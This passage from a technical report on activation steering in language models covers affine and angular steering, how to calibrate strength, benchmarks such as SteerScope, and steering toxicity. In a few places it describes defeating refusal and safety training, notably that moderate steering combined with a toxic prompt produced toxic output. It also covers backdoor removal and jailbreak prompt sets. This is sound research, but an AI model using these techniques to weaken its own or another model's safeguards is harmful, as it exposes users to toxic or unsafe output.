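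Affine steering replaces the existing component with one at a chosen level. At α = 0.5, both activations end at 0.5, with h becoming (2.5, 1.5, 1) and k becoming (2.4, 1.2, 2). k moves towards rude because it was more polite than the chosen level.

The same argument applies to removal, which sets the component to zero on the assumption that zero means "none of this behaviour". Suppose every activation in the small model had an extra 10 in its first number. The direction v would not change, but c would be 3.1 for the average rude example and 4.1 for the average polite one. Removal would set c to 0, which is 3.1 below the rude average, although the rude and polite averages are only 1 apart. The model may never have processed an activation like that. Affine steering avoids this by starting from the rude average instead of zero.

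Marshall and colleagues tested the argument on refusal. When they only added the direction, whether the model refused depended heavily on the prompt as well as on the steering strength. Affine steering narrowed the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts at any given setting, but didn't close it. In one model, which was a recurrent network rather than a transformer, removing the direction produced strings of numbers and symbols, while affine steering produced readable text.

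Users don't always want the extra control that affine steering gives. An apology and a shipping notice should probably differ in warmth, and addition preserves that difference while affine steering removes it. Fixing the level of refusal would also erase the distinction between requests a model should decline and those it should answer. Marshall and colleagues themselves note that addition may be preferable when the aim is only to bias a model towards a behaviour.

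### Rotation and the length of the activation

Adding 0.5v also lengthens h from 2.45 to 3.08. Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that steering should change only an activation's direction. Most current models rescale activations before each attention step, which discards much of the information about their length. Activations also grow longer from layer to layer, so a strength tuned at one layer is wrong at the next, while an angle means the same thing at every layer.

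Their method first computes a difference in means at every layer and uses the one most similar to the others as the first axis, a. The second axis, b, comes from principal component analysis of all these directions. The method then rotates the part of each activation that lies in the plane of a and b, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the small example, suppose a is v and b is (0, 0, 1). The part of h in the plane is (0.3, −0.1, 1), with length 1.05. Rotating it to 0° points all of that length along v, which gives (0.99, −0.33, 0). Adding back the unchanged part, (0.7, 2.1, 0), gives (1.69, 1.77, 0), which has length 2.45, the same as h. But the third number has fallen from 1 to 0, so the rotation has removed whatever that number represented.

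The plane in which activations are rotated affects the quality of the text. Vu and Nguyen rotated Qwen2.5-7B's activations through a full circle in their fixed plane, and perplexity never exceeded 2.7, compared with 2.6 without steering. Perplexity reached 33.5 when they instead used the plane containing each activation and the direction, in which addition and removal also move activations. Two 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text even with the fixed plane, unless only activations that already pointed towards the behaviour were rotated. Carefully tuned addition changed the target behaviour about as much as rotation did, so the main advantage of rotation is that it is easier to tune.

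Keeping an activation's length fixed during steering can do harm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared six steering operations in seven models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length performed close to chance. This supports steering by angle. But when activations were rotated to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the steering direction, making them 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on behaviour.

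Their proposed explanation is that a strong turn at fixed length leaves less room for other information. At a similarity of 0.7, the part of the activation perpendicular to v is 71% of the original length, and the extra 20% in length raises this to 86%. Addition never shrinks that part, so plain addition is still a reasonable choice for a first attempt at steering politeness if the researcher calibrates the strength.

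### What too little and too much look like

The invented replies below respond to a question about whether a customer can return a jacket bought in a sale. They show the order in which problems usually appear.

| Strength | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | "No. Sale items are final." | Same as without steering |
| Useful | "I'm sorry, but we can't take back sale items." | None |
| Too high | "Thank you so much for asking, we truly appreciate your kindness!" | Polite, but doesn't answer |
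| Far too high | "thank you kind thank thank you kind kind" | Broken, whatever the question |

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this pattern with a simplified model and check it in eleven real language models. As strength rises, the share of outputs showing the target concept mostly follows an S-curve, changing little at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off. Meanwhile, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, this damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage. The useful range lies where the S-curve has risen but the damage is still small.

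At extreme strengths, αv is much larger than the rest of the activation. The final rescaling then leaves almost only v, and the model makes the same predictions for every prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues pushed models hard towards "impolite", the most probable next words included "rude", "disrespectful", "insulting" and "stupid". Some of these words describe rudeness rather than express it, so an oversteered model may start naming the behaviour.

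Gao and colleagues found that the effect rose to a peak and then fell as broken outputs replaced successful ones. Part of the difference from the S-curve may come from the scoring. Their judge gave each output only one label, so a broken reply full of the right words could not also count as a success. Using a single label is safer for calibration. Perplexity alone can miss loops because repeated text is easy to predict, so it also helps to count repeated phrases and read some replies.

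### Calibrating the strength

Raw strengths do not carry over between models. For the same kind of sweep, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model and up to 500 in a Qwen model, because the Qwen activations were much shorter. It is therefore easier to express strength as a fraction of the activation's length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

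h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. For h this means adding a vector of length 1.22, or about 0.39v, which gives (2.16, 1.61, 1). The researchers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A simpler version uses the median length at the layer, so that every token gets the same push. Neither version removes the need for a sweep. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Gemma 3 needed fractions between 0.01 and 0.1.

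The sweep should include zero and both signs. A run at zero strength uses the same software as the steered runs, so it shows whether anything besides the direction has changed the output. If the program always picks the most probable token, any remaining difference between the zero run and a steered run comes from the strength. Negative strengths help check the direction, since one that increases politeness at +α should reduce it at −α. If both signs change the score the same way, as happened with sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions in Llama 2, the direction may not be controlling the behaviour on that test. Random vectors can change answers too, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* also compared each strength with ten random vectors of the same strength and chose the strength at which the real direction differed most from the random ones.

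That rule is based only on the behaviour, so it needs a limit on damage to the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength before the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. A study of 67 behaviours, for example, allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20%. Suppose politeness scores are 4, 6, 8 and 8.5 out of 10 at fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and perplexity rises by 0%, 3%, 12% and 45%. With a 20% limit, the researcher would choose 0.2 and fix it before running the test prompts.

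### Adapting the strength to each input

A fixed strength can be too high for one input and too low for another, so some methods recompute it as the model writes. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a rule that selects, from a list of candidate strengths, the largest one that keeps the next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. This limits how far the output changes, but it doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present in the activation.

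*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's activations to define a target region. The method first sorts prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behaviour on them, and treats those where it does as positive examples. It records the activation at the last token of each prompt and compresses it with principal component analysis. It then measures how far each positive example lies from the positive average, giving more weight to directions in which the examples vary little. The target region extends to the distance that contains 95% of the positive examples.

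At each steered layer and token, the method uses the largest α that keeps h + αv inside that region. Solving a quadratic equation gives this α without a search. If no α would bring the activation inside the region, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It skips layers where the direction poorly separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

Suppose the polite average is 1 on the politeness scale and 95% of polite examples lie within 0.4 of it. The highest allowed level is then 1.4, so the steering strength is 1.4 for an activation at 0, 0.7 for one at 0.7, and −0.2 for one at 1.6, which pulls it back to 1.4. In one dimension, this is the same as affine steering with the level set to 1.4. Real activations have many dimensions, and the limit also depends on the activation's values in the others, so two equally polite activations can need different strengths.

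Vogels and colleagues compared their method, In-Distribution Steering, with CAA at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the percentage of failures (replies lacking the target behaviour) that steering corrected, and it is negative when steering makes things worse. On free-form text, the average score across the six models and three behaviours was 55% for In-Distribution Steering and 32% for CAA at strength 1. In-Distribution Steering had slightly higher perplexity, at 4.7 against 4.3. It scored 52% against CAA's 5% for preferring short-term rewards and 25% against 6% for hallucination, but gained almost nothing for refusal, where the fixed strength already worked well.

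Adapting the steering strength can go wrong. MERA, another adaptive method, sets the strength from a probe's predicted error, and its average perplexity was 7.7. One of its replies began normally and then broke down into fragments of the word "here". For the behaviour being steered in that reply, MERA's average strength in Gemma-2-2B was more than twice that of In-Distribution Steering.

In-Distribution Steering also used larger strengths than CAA, on average 1.5 to 4 times as large in Gemma-2-2B. Strength alone doesn't explain its lead, since raising CAA's strength from 1 to 1.5 lowered CAA's average score to 27%. But those two values were preset, not tuned for each model and behaviour. A fixed strength chosen by a proper sweep might close much of the gap.

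## Measuring the result and comparing it with prompting

A steering setting that worked on the validation prompts may still fail on new ones or damage abilities that nobody checked, so the final test has to cover new prompts and those other abilities. It should also compare steering with the simplest alternative, asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

### What a fair test needs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the final test prompts separate. For refusal, Raj computed the direction from 275 questions, used 92 to help choose the layer and strength, and kept 91 for the final test. Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then the strength with the largest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. The limit applied to three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science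 questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a scene). Raj then kept the chosen layer and strength regardless of the final test results.

The effects on behaviour ranked in nearly the same order on validation and test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Accuracy was less consistent. With accuracy loss limited to one percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the test questions. The share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with five.

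Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be noise, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether 4% of 1,500 answers are right, with as many gains as losses. The interval then extends to about one point below zero, so a harmless setting could fail unless the benchmark is larger.

Steering with a random direction shows how much of a change comes from disturbing the model at all. Raj compared each CAA direction with a random one of the same length, one computed after shuffling the labels, and one that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. CAA did substantially better than all three. By contrast, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to use steering to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, in 16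 models. A probe direction built from six questions worked no better than random directions.

The test should also cover several steering strengths, since a direction can have different effects at different strengths, as Hewitt's four-task vector did. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Two directions that pass separately therefore need to be tested together before anyone combines them.

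For the prompting baseline, the unsteered model gets a written instruction to show the behaviour, and the same judge scores its replies to the same test prompts. The instruction should be written with as much care as goes into the direction. If a researcher tries fifty combinations of layer and strength but only one hurried sentence as the instruction, the comparison also reflects the difference in effort.

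### The logit difference

The quickest measure of steering needs no written reply. A logit is a token's raw score, before the conversion to probabilities. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measures the model's preference between two fixed answers as

m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

where the positive answer is the one that shows the behaviour. The effect of steering is the change in this preference:

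Δm = m(with steering) − m(without steering)

In the invented example from the first section, "awful" had a score of 2 and "lovely" a score of 0, so m was −2 for the kinder word. Steering changed the scores to 0.5 for "awful" and 1.5 for "lovely", so m became 1 and Δm was 3.

With only two possible answers, the probability of the positive one always rises when m rises. The logit difference is still easier to compare across prompts, because a given change in m moves probabilities less near 0% and 100%. Here, a Δm of 3 raised the probability of "lovely" from 12% to 73%. If m had started at 3, the same change would have raised it only from 95% to 99.8%.

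To summarise the effect across strengths, Braun plots the average m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a straight line. The slope is called steerability, and a negative slope means that the direction works backwards. The individual points are worth checking too. If the averages are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, from the lowest strength to the highest, the slope is 1 even though only subtracting the direction had an effect. An average over prompts can also hide anti-steerable inputs, on which m moves the wrong way.

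### What multiple-choice tests miss

A logit difference leaves out every token except the two answers. Suppose (A) has a logit of 10 and (B) a logit of 8, and strong steering changes these to 4 and 0 while raising the word "kind" to 15. The difference has doubled from 2 to 4, so the steering looks effective, but the model would now write "kind" instead of answering. Benchmarks such as MMLU can miss the same failure when researchers score them by comparing only the answer letters.

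Written replies also give errors more chances to appear. If steering had an independent 1% chance of spoiling each token, a one-letter answer would be free of errors 99% of the time, but a 100-token reply only 37% of the time. In practice errors aren't independent. The model generates each token based on the text so far, including its mistakes, so one repeated word can start a loop.

This is why Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. In their experiments, no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. If they had relied on answer letters, a broken model could have looked repaired. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) had already criticised multiple-choice and logit-difference tests for failing to capture how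 steering works in open-ended writing.

The effect of steering can also differ between two-option questions and free text. Raj found that settings chosen on two-option questions carried over unevenly to free text, and that settings that passed the three protected benchmarks could still harm abilities outside them. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's answers about risk and its risky choices. A logit difference is therefore useful for narrowing down layers and strengths, but the final test should use the kind of text that people will read.

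### Scoring written replies

One score for the whole reply is hard to interpret, since a low value could mean too little politeness, a missing answer or broken grammar. It is better to score the behaviour, relevance to the request and fluency separately. A researcher who also wants a single number can combine the three with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/behaviour + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Each score is 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is 0 if any of them is 0. A reply that scores 2 for politeness, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5 overall. The reply to the jacket question that only thanked the customer would score 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score would be 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, which is too high for a reply that never mentions the jacket.

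The result depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across replies. Suppose half the replies are polite but irrelevant (2, 0, 2) and half are relevant but rude (0, 2, 2). Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each score across replies first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The better summary is 0, because no customer received a reply that was both polite and relevant.

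These three scores do not measure whether a reply is true. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (*Beyond Multiple Choice*) steered models as they summarised texts, targeting properties such as toxicity, sentiment and readability. Steering controlled these properties, but high strengths consistently produced repetition and invented facts. A fluency judge should detect the repetition, while finding an invented fact requires comparing the summary with the original.

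### AxBench, the earlier benchmark

AxBench, published in 2025, compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. It introduced the three-part score and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Prompting beat the steering methods. Simple baselines also beat directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into many features, each with its own direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this second result, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its appendix shows randomly chosen outputs, which is good practice for any steering paper because hand-picked outputs can make almost any method look effective.

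AxBench also compared the judge with five people, who each scored 30 steered outputs. The judge agreed with the participants about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but that agreement was only moderate, so small differences between methods on this scale don't mean much.

AxBench measured side effects only through relevance and fluency, so a method could score well while making the model worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

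### SteerScope

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published a much broader set of tests, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They compared 23 methods on two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 500 concepts. For each concept, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote 72 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept.

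The methods ranged from difference in means to trained directions and auxiliary networks that generate a steering change from a written description. Four baselines did not edit the activations directly, and two of these used prompts. The main prompt baseline, called "prompting" below, used an instruction that DeepSeek wrote for each concept, and the other put the concept into a fixed sentence. The remaining two baselines were full fine-tuning and LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights.

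SteerScope has 15 metrics:

| What they cover | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | How clearly the reply expresses the concept |
| Language | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance, knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH), following exact instructions (IFEval) |
| Safety and reliability | Two measures of social bias, attack success rate, refusal of harmless requests, truthfulness |
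| Properties of the method | Gain kept in other languages, examples needed, sensitivity to which examples are used |

Eleven of these metrics measure side effects. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the metric's range and average the eleven with equal weight, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. The separate scores are still necessary because the average can hide a severe loss on one metric. If one metric fell across its whole range and the other ten stayed the same, the composite would rise by only 0.09.

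No activation method beat prompting on the trade-off between effect and side effects. In both models, any method that produced stronger expression of the concept than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Prompting did not have the strongest effect, however. A-PSR, a trained method, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, on a scale from 0 to 2, but its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the effect.

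The result barely depends on weighting the side effects equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects and checked whether any other method, including fine-tuning, had both a stronger effect and a lower composite than prompting. In more than 99.8% of the draws, none did. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model, so someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might find a steering method that suits them better than prompting.

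Methods that compute a direction without training it, including difference in means, did worst. Yang and colleagues suggest that training gives a method feedback on the replies it causes, whereas a difference in averages is never checked against any reply. The difference-in-means direction still carried information about the concepts. It raised the overall score in English, which combines concept, relevance and fluency, by 0.22 in the 2B model and 0.35 in the 9B model. A control direction computed from randomly divided examples changed the score by −0.01 and 0.03, respectively. Two published steering methods scored below this control in the 9B model, so every comparison should include it.

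Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities slightly. In the 2B model, some methods raised MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain therefore seems to come from what the direction represents, because if any small disturbance helped, the reversed direction should have helped too.

### Results in other languages

Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method based on overall score and used it on matching prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares four methods, with gains and losses measured against the unsteered model in the same language on a scale from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average of the four languages besides English. The last column shows the overall score gain in those four languages as a share of the gain in English.

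| Model and method | Concept gain: English / other | Relevance loss: English / other | Fluency loss: English / other | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| 2B, difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
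| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 95% |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 96% |
| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 94% |
| 9B, difference in means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 88% |

In English, difference in means had about a third of the effect of prompting on the 2B model and reduced relevance more than twice as much. In the other languages, its effect on the target concept was as strong as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, so less than half of its overall gain remained.

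Of the 13 methods whose English gain in the 2B model was large enough to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency. If only the target behaviour had been scored, steering would have appeared to transfer well.

A method can keep a high share of its English gain in other languages even when that gain is small, so readers need both figures. A linear probe direction in the 9B model kept 123%, the highest share of any method. Its overall gain rose from 0.21 in English to 0.26 in other languages, about a quarter of the gain from prompting.

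### The case for steering

The main argument for steering is still that its strength can be adjusted, whereas the effect of rewording a prompt is hard to predict. SteerScope's fixed sentence told the model to include content related to the concept even if it made no sense. In the 9B model, this sentence raised concept expression in English by 1.45, compared with 1.08 for the prompts that DeepSeek wrote, but it lowered relevance by 0.51 instead of 0.04. In the 2B model, it raised concept expression by only 0.77, compared with 0.96 for DeepSeek's prompts.

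A-PSR also shows that steering can outperform prompting on the target behaviour. In English, its overall gain was 0.95 in the 2B model and 1.18 in the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting. It would beat prompting on AxBench's measure, and it falls behind only when the other side effects count too.

The method works by imitating successful prompts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, the researchers take two prompts that differ only in an instruction to show the behaviour, and generate a reply from the one with the instruction. They can discard replies that lack the behaviour or don't make sense. They then run the model on each prompt followed by the same reply, and compare the activations to see what the instruction changed at every token.

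Training looks for a simple rule that reproduces these differences:

h′ = h + αλ(h)v, with λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

Here v is the direction, while w and b set how strongly to push each token. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0) and b is −2. The activation (1, 2, 1) gives 1 − 2 = −1, so λ is 0 and the token stays unchanged. The activation (3, 1, 2) gives 3 − 2 = 1, so λ is 1 and the token gets the full push. Plain CAA would push both equally. A-PSR learns such a rule for every layer, and α still adjusts the overall strength. Because training can leave out the failed replies, the method can outperform the prompts it imitates.

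A-PSR requires more data and training. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it fell behind prompting on overall gain in both models, by 0.63 to 0.79 in the 2B model and 0.91 to 1.06 in the 9B model. With 24 examples, difference in means gained only 0.03 in the 2B model, less than the typical variation of 0.04 between sets of examples, so the choice of examples could determine whether it helped at all. In the 9B model it gained 0.21.

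With LoRA fine-tuning, the 2B model expressed concepts somewhat more strongly than with prompting, while the 9B model expressed them less strongly. LoRA also reduced relevance more than prompting in both models. Prompting is the sensible first choice for a developer who can write a good instruction and trust that it will stay in force. Steering is more attractive when the wording gives too little control, or when users can override the instruction with their own.

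### How far the comparison applies

Both SteerScope models belong to one family from 2024 and are small by current standards. Moving from 2B to 9B didn't clearly favour prompting or steering, since prompting, A-PSR and difference in means all had larger overall gains in the bigger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared three ways of steering a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, towards honesty and compassion. The damage to the model's capabilities depended heavily on the method. The most robust method kept MMLU accuracy within about three points of the unsteered model, while the worst fell below the baseline on all three capability benchmarks.

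The choice of layer probably put difference in means at a disadvantage. Every single-layer method in SteerScope steered at layer 20, about 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. Yang and colleagues chose layer 20 to match earlier work on three of the trained methods and did not search for the best layer for each other method. Difference in means did much better in the 9B model, where layer 20 is near the middle, but the models also differ in size, so we can't tell how much the layer contributed. A-PSR had the advantage of steering at every layer. In the 2B model, it raised concept expression in English by 1.31, compared with only 0.78 for its single-layer version.

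Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English prompts and concepts as in their main results. This also favored the steering methods, because the chosen strength could score well partly by luck, while prompting had only one setting. Steering still didn't achieve a better trade-off than prompting, so this flaw makes the finding more convincing.

The largest gap is between the concepts SteerScope tested and the behaviours this report covers. The concepts came from a list of features a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma 2, and the prompts asked for content related to each one. Most were therefore easier targets than toxicity, refusal or politeness, as the wedding direction was. Each of these three behaviours needs its own test, because steering might compare better or worse with prompting on any of them.

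## Steering toxicity

Toxicity is the easiest of the three behaviours to test at scale, because researchers have large collections of prompts that draw out toxic text and classifiers that score the results automatically. The main difficulty is that text with a low toxicity score isn't necessarily any better for the reader.

### Contrast examples and test prompts

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentence snippets from the web, each scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (very toxic). Researchers can use these scores to choose contrast examples quickly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) drew one group from prompts scoring at most 0.1 and the other from prompts scoring at least 0.8. Groups chosen this way may differ in topic as well as toxicity. Braun and colleagues avoided this by having Claude 3 Sonnet write pairs of short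 texts on 20 subjects, where each pair gave the same information in a hostile and a neutral version. They used 100 pairs, because adding more hardly changed the direction.

Most studies test steering by having the model continue snippets from RealToxicityPrompts, often a random sample of 1,000. Others use harder prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), for example, used about 1,199 "challenging" prompts and some from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 longer prompts in 17 languages. Models produce more toxic text in response to harder prompts, which leaves more for steering to remove, so results from different prompt sets aren't comparable.

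Few people prompt a chatbot with half a sentence from a web page, so *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced TET, a set of 2,546 prompts filtered from over a million real conversations with 25 models. Some of the prompts are jailbreaks, worded to get around a model's safety training.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) includes the measurements researchers usually take alongside toxicity. It scored the toxicity of continuations with a classifier and a model judge, tested knowledge with MMLU, and measured perplexity in two ways. The first is the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which shows whether steering has damaged its handling of ordinary text but can miss broken replies to toxic prompts. The second is a separate model's perplexity on the steered output. Neither measures whether the output is relevant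 to the prompt.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Many of these results rely on Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They note that the people labelling its training data could mark a comment as toxic even if it met only one half of that definition. The classifier also scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom, and it processes only the first 501 characters, so it could miss abuse later in a long reply.

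Classifiers often flag harmless text because of the words it contains. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), two other classifiers flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of harmless examples of queer slang. Dialect also affects classifiers' ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers rated tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in Standard American English.

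They also miss hostility expressed without the usual words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely too heavily on group names, so they flag harmless text that names a group and struggle to detect hateful text that only implies the group it targets.

These errors can affect the steering direction as well as the final score. Suppose a classifier rates harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, and a researcher uses its scores to pick the toxic examples. The direction will then point partly away from mentioning gay people, so steering makes such mentions rarer, and the same classifier gives the output a lower toxicity score. Scoring the output with a different classifier helps, but less so if both were trained on the same labelled comments.

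Perspective scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce results that depend on new Perspective scores. Many recent studies instead use downloadable classifiers, which make the same kinds of mistakes but don't change over time.

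### Early results

Turner and colleagues tested activation addition on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, repeating the draw five times. They used Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured relevance as the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meaning of the prompt and of the continuation.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
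|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3, no steering | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3, activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering reduced toxicity by 16% in OPT and 5% in Llama 3. Relevance fell in both, so some of the improvement may have come because the text moved away from unpleasant subjects. The very poor prompting result isn't a fair comparison, because Turner and colleagues took it from earlier work that sampled words more randomly, which raises perplexity by itself.

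Later the same year, Jorgensen and colleagues used mean-centring to make a "loving" direction, which reduced toxicity more than activation addition with "Love" and "Hate" did. However, the classifier that scored the continuations was trained on Jigsaw comments, the same source as the toxic prompts. The result might have been weaker with a classifier trained on other text.

### Safety training and summaries

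Braun and colleagues steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tried steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles, and scored toxicity with two classifiers. Subtracting the toxicity direction had no measurable effect because the summaries were almost never toxic without steering. A test of toxicity reduction needs prompts that produce some toxicity without steering.

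They also added the direction to see how well safety training resists it. The same method easily shifted sentiment, readability and topic, but toxicity usually appeared only at strengths above 2. At those strengths, the text often just repeated toxic words. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average toxicity score was 0.00 at strength 1 and 0.10 at strength 2, and asking for toxic language in the prompt raised the score only to 0.01. Text quality also fell at lower strengths than with sentiment steering.

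Combining steering with prompting had a much larger effect. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, moderate steering strengths raised toxicity strongly only when the model was also prompted to be toxic, and the text didn't become completely incoherent. A model that resists each method alone may therefore still become toxic when the two are combined. The combination also gave the strongest control over the other properties. Steering alone beat prompting mainly in the smaller models, and the two were about equal in the larger ones.

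Braun and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't test the same models without it. The task may also have contributed, since there is little reason for a summary of a neutral article to contain insults. Comparing each model before and after safety training, on the same articles, would help separate the two explanations.

A model's pretraining data also affects how well steering works. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same clean web text plus different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. As the share of 4chan posts rose from 0 to 25% of the training data, the unsteered models became more toxic, but with strong steering away from toxicity, output toxicity first fell and then rose again.

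Their explanation is that a model that rarely encounters toxic text represents toxicity in directions it also uses for other things, which makes toxicity harder to remove without affecting them. Probes did detect toxicity better in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts than in the one trained without any. This suggests that filtering out all toxic text can make later steering less effective, though the evidence comes from one small model design.

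### Steering only when toxicity appears

Most text isn't toxic, so steering every token mostly changes text that had nothing wrong with it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate that estimates how toxic each token's activation looks and scales the steering accordingly. With CAA, the change is

h′ = h + αg(h)v, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

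The gate g is always between 0 and 1. At strength 2, a token with w · h + b = 2 has a g of 0.88 and receives 1.76v, while a token with w · h + b = −3 has a g of 0.05 and receives only about 0.1v. A-PSR also adjusts the push for each token, but its rule is trained to imitate prompts, whereas this gate is trained on toxic and harmless sentences.

The method needs very little data. The researchers used 32 toxic sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, 32 non-toxic ones as the target for steering, and another 32 non-toxic ones as controls that steering should leave alone. They computed the direction from the toxic and target sentences, and trained a separate gate for each steered layer on the toxic and control ones. Because the words that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, they trained the gates on activations averaged over each sentence. They first compressed these averages to five numbers with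 principal component analysis, because with only 64 sentences and more than a thousand numbers in each activation, a classifier could otherwise separate the two groups by chance.

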